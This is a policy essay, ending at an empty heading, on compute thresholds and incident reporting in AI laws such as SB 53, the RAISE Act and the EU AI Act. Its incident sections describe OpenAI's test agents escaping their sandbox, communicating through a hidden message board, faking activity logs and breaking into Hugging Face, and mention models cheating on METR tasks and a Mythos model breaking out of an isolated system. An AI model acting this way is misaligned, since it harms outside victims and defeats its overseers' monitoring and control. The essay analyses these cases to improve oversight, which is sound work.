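OpenAI decided when to publish its record of pretraining loss, and a government that wants such figures sooner has to require them by law. Most laws on advanced AI so far rely on compute, meaning either the arithmetic operations used to train a model or the chips that perform them. A company has to plan and pay for a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute a model will need long before anyone can test what the model can do. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended that regulators use training compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then help decide what their developers had to do.

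### Training runs, data centres and cloud customers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, called for three kinds of report:

- **From developers.** A company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security measures, who held the model's weights and how the model did in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.
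- **From owners of data centres.** Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report where it was and how powerful it was.
- **From cloud companies.** The department was to propose rules under which American providers would report foreign customers who rented enough compute to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

A developer's report describes one model. A register of data centres shows where someone could train an unreported model. A cloud report links a machine to the customer renting it, which is useful because developers can train models on rented chips. Officials can also check the reports against one another. A cluster at the order's threshold, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, performs 10^26 operations in about 29 days. If officials knew of such a cluster and nobody had reported a training run, they could ask what it was being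 used for.

They never got to do this routinely. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the first two reports quarterly and extended them to activity planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finished the regulation or a separate one for cloud companies. In California, an early text of SB 1047, reproduced in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required operators of computing clusters to have written procedures for any customer using enough compute to train a covered model. The governor vetoed the bill, and the state laws passed since impose duties only on developers.

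### Counting the operations

For most large models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of pretraining compute:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

To predict each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens therefore needs

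6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations,

just under a threshold of 10^26. Another four trillion tokens would take it over. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula counts only the parameters in use.

Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count, because the model writes much of the text it trains on. Suppose the same model writes three trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. The training adds 9 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 9.9 × 10^25, still under the threshold. Generating the attempts takes two operations per parameter per token, or another 3 × 10^24. Including those operations brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If a law refers only to "training compute", a company near the threshold can choose whether to count them.

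An auditor can check the total by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that for 26 days, they also perform about 9 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission's guidelines accept either method. Under both, the total is ambiguous because chips work faster with less precise numbers. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, counts every operation equally regardless of precision, so two companies with the same total may have used quite different amounts of hardware.

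### Whom the laws cover

The EU's AI Act has the lowest general threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as test results or the number of business users. The developer must state the training compute in its technical documentation, which regulators can demand.

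SB 53 sets a compute threshold ten times higher. According to National Law Review, the law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its most demanding duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

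SB 53 uses compute to determine which companies it covers but doesn't require them to report how much they use. The transparency report for a new model must include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it need not show whether training runs have grown or shrunk. The law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could reveal more about abrupt capability growth than a compute figure would, but their content depends on what each company decides to assess.

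According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the draft law in response to opposition. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped independent audits.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models that cost more than $5 million and were made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the act close to California's law, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

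The choice of definition would have mattered more under the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, because it would have left states little room to cover a dangerous developer that the federal definition missed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Trahan's November version adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, and a single large training run is a poor sign of that risk.

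### Better methods need less compute

A fixed threshold assumes that a given amount of compute buys about the same capability from one year to the next, but it buys much more each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. This makes it possible to ask how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. They put the improvement at about sixfold a year. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, then after t years it needs

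10^26 / 6^t.

That is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It falls below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

The sixfold figure is an estimate from past models, and it describes catching up with a known capability, which is easier than reaching a new one. If the true rate were threefold, matching the same capability after two years would still take 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold. At either rate, the compute needed would fall below California's threshold from the start of the first year, because the original model was exactly at that threshold.

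In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had usually been too high. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in a forum discussion of the announcement (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models and now thinks at least some of them took less than 10^26.

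A model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, so California could not have required Anthropic to publish a transparency report for it. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway. The company itself is probably still covered, because a single model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Nesov points out that Kaplan said "most" models, so the larger Mythos and Fable models could be above it.

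The greater weakness is that SB 53 would impose no obligations on a company that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if it used methods as good as Anthropic's, trained every model with 9 × 10^25 operations, earned billions of dollars and led the world. The EU's rules would cover the same company by a wide margin. That margin is less secure than it looks, because Kaplan added that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26.

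Distillation could widen the gap. A company might train a very large model for internal use and sell a smaller one distilled from it. SB 53 counts the compute used for the smaller model and any earlier version of it, but its definition doesn't mention the compute used for a separate teacher model. New York's original text addressed distillation directly, which was a good reason to keep that clause.

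### Would updating the number be enough?

If growth is gradual, a legislature or agency could change the reporting threshold every year or two, though it would first have to decide whether to raise or lower it.

Better methods are a reason to lower the threshold, but larger training budgets are a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford a run that was once exceptional. Epoch AI concludes that under any law with a fixed threshold, regulators must either handle many models or raise the threshold over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. The forecast assumes that training runs will keep growing, so Kaplan's figures suggest it may be too high. Even so, many of the models above the threshold will be unremarkable by then.

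Which way a compute threshold should move depends on what the law is for. Some dangers depend on a model being the best in the world, and a threshold meant for those should follow the frontier. Kumar and Manning consider one that does so automatically, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover a fairly stable 14 to 16 models a year. But if one company trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, this rule would stop covering everything below 2 × 10^26, including most of the Claude models that Kaplan describes.

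Other dangers begin at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. For these, the compute threshold has to fall every year, until it covers universities and small companies whose models are otherwise harmless. Heim and Koessler's advice helps with this, because a low threshold does little damage if crossing it requires only a short notification and a test. Requiring an annual audit instead would make it much more expensive.

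Changing the number also takes time. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that stands unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. California's legislators considered giving the Attorney General a similar power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, but removed it, according to the Assembly's analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology sends the legislature recommendations, which the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists as due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

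The instructions for that review are sensible. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the California Department of Technology to look for simple definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. But the department accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan published the most relevant evidence. A change passed in the 2027 legislative session would normally take effect in January 2028, 19 months after comments closed. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls about seventeenfold over those 19 months.

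An agency that revises its threshold once a year can allow for the delay by setting the threshold lower. To catch every model as capable as today's 10^26-operation models until the next revision, it should set the threshold at about 1.7 × 10^25 operations now. Under gradual growth, this margin and yearly revisions should be enough for the threshold to work as a filter. They would not be enough if methods improved sixfold in two months, as they might if AI systems took over the research.

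### What chips and research compute still show

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A training threshold misses most of this compute because it applies to one model at a time. A company could run a thousand experiments of 10^24 operations each, using 10^27 in all, and none would come near a legal threshold. If abrupt growth comes from AI systems doing research, it would happen in those experiments.

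Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a way to estimate how much they matter. Tadepalli uses a model in which

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI makes a company's research labour four times as productive and its research compute stays the same, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. Progress becomes 2.9 times as fast if the company also doubles its research compute, but only 1.6 times as fast if a rule makes it halve that compute. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more chips, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. On this view, tracking research compute would let a regulator see much of what drives the pace of progress.

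By the same equation, if AI multiplied research labour by a hundred, progress would be nearly 13 times as fast with no change in research compute, and the regulator would miss it. Whether anything like that could happen depends on the exponents. This is the question about experiments and chips on which Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two models. A company that reported its research compute alongside its progress would at least give outsiders data for settling it.

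Several people have proposed compute reporting. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want each company to keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would record the hours of chip time, the type of chip, the user, the model and the purpose, such as research, serving customers or monitoring. The company would weight the hours by the power of the chip, add them up and publish the share used for each purpose. In their illustration, a company at full speed uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research, and one that has agreed to slow down uses 20%.

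Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version is too easy to cheat. A company under pressure would have a strong incentive to label research as customer service. They think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat, which would be accurate enough to distinguish 20% from 66% but not to enforce a cap precisely.

Compute reporting also requires a definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest definition would include everything an AI company does. They exclude some safety work, so that companies can do more of it under a limit on capabilities. They also exclude some product work, partly because giving outside users access spreads information about what models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work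 as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. Small jobs don't matter much either way. Overcounting is reasonable for a limit on total compute, but published figures would then overstate the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, and journalists and legislators would need to know that.

Companies have started to publish some of this themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic offers the public three measures: the division of its compute, the share of AI research done by AI, and the oversight of its agents. California has moved towards putting the idea into law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for more transparency about automated AI research and a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

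A bill followed in December. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it would limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving companies may use for self-improvement, and require monthly, independently verified safety reports. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. At Ho and colleagues' rate, methods improve by a factor of about 1.6 in three months, compared with 17 in the time it takes to change SB 53's definitions. Adjusting the caps is a good candidate for a legislature to delegate to an agency.

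Reports from a few AI companies would leave out most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, and that the leading developers probably used less than half even when Google's and Meta's laboratories are included. The rest belongs to cloud companies, other businesses and governments. Only a register of data centres would show a new developer assembling enough compute to matter, and the state laws do not create one.

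A register also becomes less effective as methods improve. If a run of 10^26 operations takes 100,000 chips about a month today, then at a sixfold improvement a year, about 17,000 of the same chips could reach the same capability in a month next year, and about 2,800 the year after. A cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but 2,800 would fit in an ordinary data centre. This is why backslashN regards Kaplan's figures as very bad news for international agreements that depend on finding chips, and another commenter concludes that the pause in Plan A could not last as long as its planners hoped.

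Nesov is less alarmed, arguing that what matters is how much compute dangerous capabilities need, and that the strongest models probably still need a lot. If Anthropic trained Fable 5.0 with 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. These figures are a commenter's guesses, and Kaplan's statement shows how wrong such guesses can be. Still, they show that a register gives good information about the next frontier model, but worse information about copies of the last one as methods improve.

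Even complete and honest reports on chips would miss abrupt growth caused by better training methods. If a company found a much better method and kept the same number of chips doing the same kinds of work, its reports would stay the same from month to month while its models improved enormously. Only measuring the models themselves would reveal the change.

### Counting companies instead of operations

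If compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, a law could cover companies according to their size or spending. California's law does this in part, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make in implementing it. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, it would apply to a company that spent at least $100 million in total over the previous year, if at least one of its models had cost $5 million or more. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, includes tests such as a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research, or more than 500 employees in AI work.

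These tests have different blind spots. The companies in the table are invented.

| Company | EU, 10^25 operations | SB 53, full duties | Spending test like Michigan's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $2 billion; largest model took 9 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| No revenue; spends $2 billion; keeps a model of 3 × 10^26 for internal use | Not covered until it offers the model in the EU | Lighter duties only | Covered |
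| Spends $30 million in all; releases an open-weight model of 1.7 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

People who expect abrupt growth should worry most about the second company, which sells nothing and uses its best model to do research. Under a revenue test it counts as small, however many chips it has, so total spending on research is a much better test for internal use. The third company, which a spending test would miss, is more worrying for someone concerned about misuse, because anyone can download its model.

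Spending on a single model, like a compute threshold, becomes a worse test over time. If a capability costs $100 million to train this year and methods improve sixfold, it will cost about $17 million next year even if chips get no cheaper. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* raised its dollar amounts every year for inflation, even though cheaper training was a reason to lower them. A company's total research budget is more stable, because it usually spends what it saves on one training run on more research.

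Company tests also have practical problems. The previous year's figures are out of date for a start-up that raises several billion dollars in a few months. A bank might spend $100 million a year running AI without developing any, so the law has to define which spending counts as development. A developer can also split into several companies, which is why SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliates. But financial accounts are easier to audit than counts of computing operations, and better algorithms don't change which company employs the researchers.

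The sensible rule is to cover any company that has a large research budget, a large amount of research compute, or a model above a fairly low training threshold. This would cover all three companies in the table. SB 53 applies its full duties only to companies with both high compute and high revenue, which keeps the number of companies small and means that any weakness in either test can let a company avoid those duties.

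### The cost of knowing

AI companies already measure how much compute each team uses, since chips are among their largest expenses. Sending a government the total for each large training run and a yearly list of data centres would take little work. Winter and Bullock's description of five companies sending an email every few months is roughly accurate for this kind of reporting.

Detailed records of research compute are more burdensome. A company would have to label millions of jobs consistently and pay auditors to check the labels. The records would also show competitors which methods it was prioritizing, and foreign intelligence services would want them too. A government could ask for the details in confidence and publish only broad shares, but it would then have to keep the details secure. The expense would be hard to justify for a company far from the frontier.

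The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair argument for simple compute reports if growth is gradual. The reports would cost little, and over several years they would show whether training was getting bigger, cheaper or both, which Kaplan's one announcement could not show.

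If growth is abrupt, the value of compute reporting depends on its timing. A large training run can take three months or more, so a notice at the start, like the EU's, gives an authority time to prepare before the model exists. A quarterly report can leave officials three months behind, and capability grows by a factor of about 1.7 in that time at METR's doubling time of four months. Monthly reports reduce the factor to about 1.2. Monthly totals for research compute from perhaps ten companies would be worth the expense if there is even a modest chance of abrupt growth, provided that someone in the office receiving them knows what a sudden rise would mean and whom to call.

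## Incident reporting and incident databases

A model's behaviour sometimes reveals abilities that compute reports don't show. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, outsiders learned how well AI agents could hack and work together. Incident reporting is meant to spread such knowledge early. Some systems rely on editors or software to collect cases from the news, and others on laws that require companies to report certain events to a government office.

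### Databases built from news

The AI Incident Database is a public archive whose editors gather the reports about each event on one page, with any response from the company. Its page on the Hugging Face break-in, *Incident 1604*, has 12 reports from newspapers, independent researchers and the two companies. The editors add a short chronology, name the organisations and AI systems involved, and link to similar cases. A company planning its own hacking tests can use the page to check whether it is about to make the same mistakes.

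Outside reporting can also supply facts a company would probably leave out. One New York Times article on the page is about two OpenAI employees who raised an alarm with top executives months earlier and were ignored.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, runs a more automated version. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects and classifies events from news sources around the world. A hazard is an event that could have led to harm, so the monitor can include near misses, but only those the press reports.

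That is the main weakness of counting incidents from the news. The number of recorded events is roughly

actual events × share that becomes public × share of those that the press covers.

Suppose 200 incidents occur in a year, 10% of them become public, and the press covers half of those. A database built from press reports would record 10. Now suppose a scandal makes companies more open and journalists more attentive, so that 30% become public and the press covers 80% of those. The database would record 48, even though AI had become no more dangerous.

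In late July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* named only OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, in which a model gets out of the environment meant to hold it. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked outside systems during tests. Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. A chart based on publication dates would show a sudden increase in July and August, but part of that increase came from people starting to look for incidents.

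Incident counts are also hard to interpret because a single entry can cover many agents or many actions. The database counts the Hugging Face break-in as one incident, though about 700 agents took part. It also counts as one incident a September case in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites 53 times. Dates can be uncertain too. The database lists the break-in under 11 July, a date its editors inferred from Hugging Face's account, while OpenAI's timeline shows agents getting onto the internet without permission on 26 May. These databases are therefore much more useful for studying individual cases than for measuring how fast AI risk is growing.

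### What aviation learned from near misses

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

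The US created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to collect reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA runs the system because NASA does not regulate airlines. It removes names from the reports, looks for hazards and sends out alerts. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

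Near misses are useful because they are more common than crashes, and the people involved survive and can explain what happened. The waiver of penalties gives them a reason to report. Databases built from news reports offer no similar incentive, since an engineer who catches a fault in time has little reason to tell a journalist.

The comparison with AI has limits. Airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one flight stays useful for years, while an AI company may replace a model within months. Anonymity is also harder to protect because there are only a few leading AI companies, compared with thousands of pilots. Most readers could guess whose agents had broken into a large website for sharing AI models.

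### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law reserves that term for events that could kill or badly injure over 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage.
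- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause covers an event that has not yet hurt anyone. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill just before it passed, describes a concession to opponents that narrowed some kinds of incident to those that caused harm. A California State Senate press release gives major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of what companies must report, but under the final text most such events qualify only if the harm is severe.

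New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois use the same definition as California's law. The EU's AI Act instead refers to "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the act, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets reporting deadlines.

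| Rules | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm |

SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so a company that finds something alarming outside that definition has no urgent duty under the rule. The law also encourages but does not require companies to report incidents involving models below its compute threshold, which include most of the Claude models released in 2026.

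### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In mid-2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models had reduced safeguards and ran in an environment meant to have no internet access.

The first signs of trouble came in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a makeshift message board and other agents getting onto the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Staff on call traced the alert to agents using the message board to move through the company's network, and decided the test could continue.

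On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened a formal incident the next day, closed the holes it knew about and let the tests resume. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. They found Hugging Face login details on 10 July and spread through its servers over the next few days.

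Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July. This time the security team began to stop the tests, and a day later it linked OpenAI's agents to the attack. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and made its role public on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and described its findings as preliminary. It published a full technical report on 26 August, the day METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published their own investigation.

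OpenAI made its first public statement about eight weeks after it first observed the problem, and gave a full account about five weeks after that. It had noticed the problem early, but different teams held different parts of the evidence. The company now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The 27 June alert is a good example of a near miss. Agents had escaped their limits, but nobody outside the company had yet suffered serious harm, and the main break-in was still two weeks away. A rule requiring on-call staff to write down what they had seen and send it to a second office might have helped someone connect the evidence. But the staff believed no further action was necessary, and they might have reported just that.

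### Why California's law did not cover it

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later added that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already gone through the definition clause by clause. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which left only the deception clause. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the agents might just have used every available means to solve their tasks. That explanation became harder to argue for in late August, when METR reported that agents had faked parts of their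 activity logs.

The law's exception for tests covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". News reports pointed to this exception, and KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to test whether agents would deceive the company or attack a stranger. The exception better fits an earlier experiment at Anthropic, in which a researcher challenged a version of the Mythos model to break out of an isolated system. Even there, the model went further than the researcher had asked, so it is unclear how much of its behaviour the exception would cover.

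The most likely obstacle is the requirement that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest part to satisfy, because the incident fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. One could reasonably argue that the incident did meet the requirement, since OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. But a company deciding whether to file a report has a strong incentive to read the requirement narrowly.

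Another problem with SB 53's definition is that a company need not report an event until it has decided that the event points to greater danger, which is the very judgment officials want the reports to help them make. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face incident would qualify on all three grounds.

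### Would a report have arrived in time?

If the law had covered the incident, the reporting deadline would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" it, and there are several plausible dates for that.

| If discovery was on | Due after 72 hours | Due after 5 days | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 19 July | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |

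A 72-hour deadline running from 27 June or 5 July would have required a report to officials before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired in the middle of the break-in even if it ran from 27 June. If the discovery date was 19 July, OpenAI told the public before any of the deadlines would have expired.

The starting date of a reporting deadline matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI could say in good faith that it discovered the incident only on 19 July, because that was when its security leaders began to understand it. A better rule would start the deadline period when anyone at the company observes a defined event, such as an agent reaching the internet from an environment meant to block it. Staff can recognise such an event within minutes, whereas it took weeks to establish what the agents were doing and why.

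In Europe, the code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches would fit an event like this one. But the EU's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release was the main cause. A company could argue that it had nothing to report until the agents did harm with a model it was already selling.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

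On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for rules that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger security rules throughout a model's development.

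This would close the most obvious gap, and it matters that the request came from a company that had not supported SB 53 until after the governor signed it. But the proposed definition is narrow. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face and perhaps failed attempts on other companies, but it would not clearly cover what the agents did inside OpenAI, where they gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets. Someone worried about losing control of AI would want to know about that even if the agents had never tried to access another company's systems.

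OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was already doubtful that an amendment could pass in time. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom signed a law in September that sets up certification for independent organisations to examine AI models for safety risks, but such examinations differ from a duty to report incidents. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

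### The limits of self-reporting

A company that reports on itself decides what to look for and how much to tell. Three days after OpenAI's first statement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that people in the industry were pressing OpenAI to explain the models' behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. It later published the report, although no law required it to, and wrote frankly in it about the missed warnings.

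The outside investigation was also limited. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could study only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved but poor evidence of OpenAI's response, which a regulator would most need to know about.

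A report under SB 53 would have added little. It has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list questions officials would want to ask, including how the company detected the breach, how long it took to stop it, whether similar incidents had happened before and when testing would resume. They recommend giving agencies the power to investigate, because nobody can put every useful question on a form in advance.

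A lack of reports is also hard to interpret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary is nearly empty, readers won't be able to tell whether little happened, the definition excluded what did happen, or companies didn't report it. The threat of fines is unlikely to rule out the last explanation, because legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to face the law's full duties.

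Victims are a useful check on developers' reporting because they have less reason to stay silent. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI did, and OpenAI could match that announcement with its own records. SB 53 already requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, though the office need not review them. An authority that received reports from both victims and developers could compare them, and might have linked a strange intrusion at one company to runaway agents at another sooner than OpenAI did.

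### Too many reports

Broader definitions of an incident bring in more trivial events. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely" tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. If companies had to file a separate report each time, officials would soon stop reading them. The expert group behind SB 53 warned that adverse events would be hard to define and that governments might lack the resources to monitor reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

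Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a month, of which five are serious. Its staff correctly flag 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, which leaves about 54 cases to investigate, only one in twelve of them serious. A narrower reporting rule that cuts the total to 100 reports but loses one of the serious ones leaves about eight cases, nearly half of them serious. The narrower rule is better for an office with three investigators, but an office with thirty should prefer the broader one, because it has enough staff to investigate the false alarms and the narrower rule would exclude a serious report.

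Companies can also report common behaviour as a rate. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment and communicated without permission. Monthly figures for each behaviour would have shown the rise without a separate report for every instance. However, OpenAI found these trends using monitoring that it had improved after the incident, so a duty to report the rates would help only if companies also had to measure them properly.

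The burden on companies depends mostly on how much they have to write during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a simple notice at once and the details later if a full report would interfere with its response. They also warn against tying reports to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for those assessments, since a company could then avoid reporting by assessing less.

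### Who gets to read them

Companies will be more candid if their reports stay confidential, and some details have to stay secret for a while. Publicly describing an unpatched security flaw would help attackers, which is why OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaws its agents had found. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government.

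But people learn very little from a confidential report that stays in one office. United's warning about the approach to Washington was accurate, but it reached only United's pilots. SB 53 doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to warn other AI companies or likely victims, and the office's annual summary must be anonymized and aggregated. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to alert vulnerable companies directly, and to share reports with federal agencies and close allies. They point out that much of the best analysis of the Hugging Face incident came from outsiders who could read about it, including employees of OpenAI's competitors.

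Aviation's offer of leniency is harder to copy. After the incident, California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI, and Alabama's sent the company a subpoena. Other companies may have concluded that it is safer to say nothing. Immunity for a company whose carelessness hurt someone would be hard to defend, and the aviation system does not offer it for accidents either. A government could still promise not to punish a company for near misses it reports within three days, while keeping full penalties for those it hides.

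### Learning under gradual and abrupt growth

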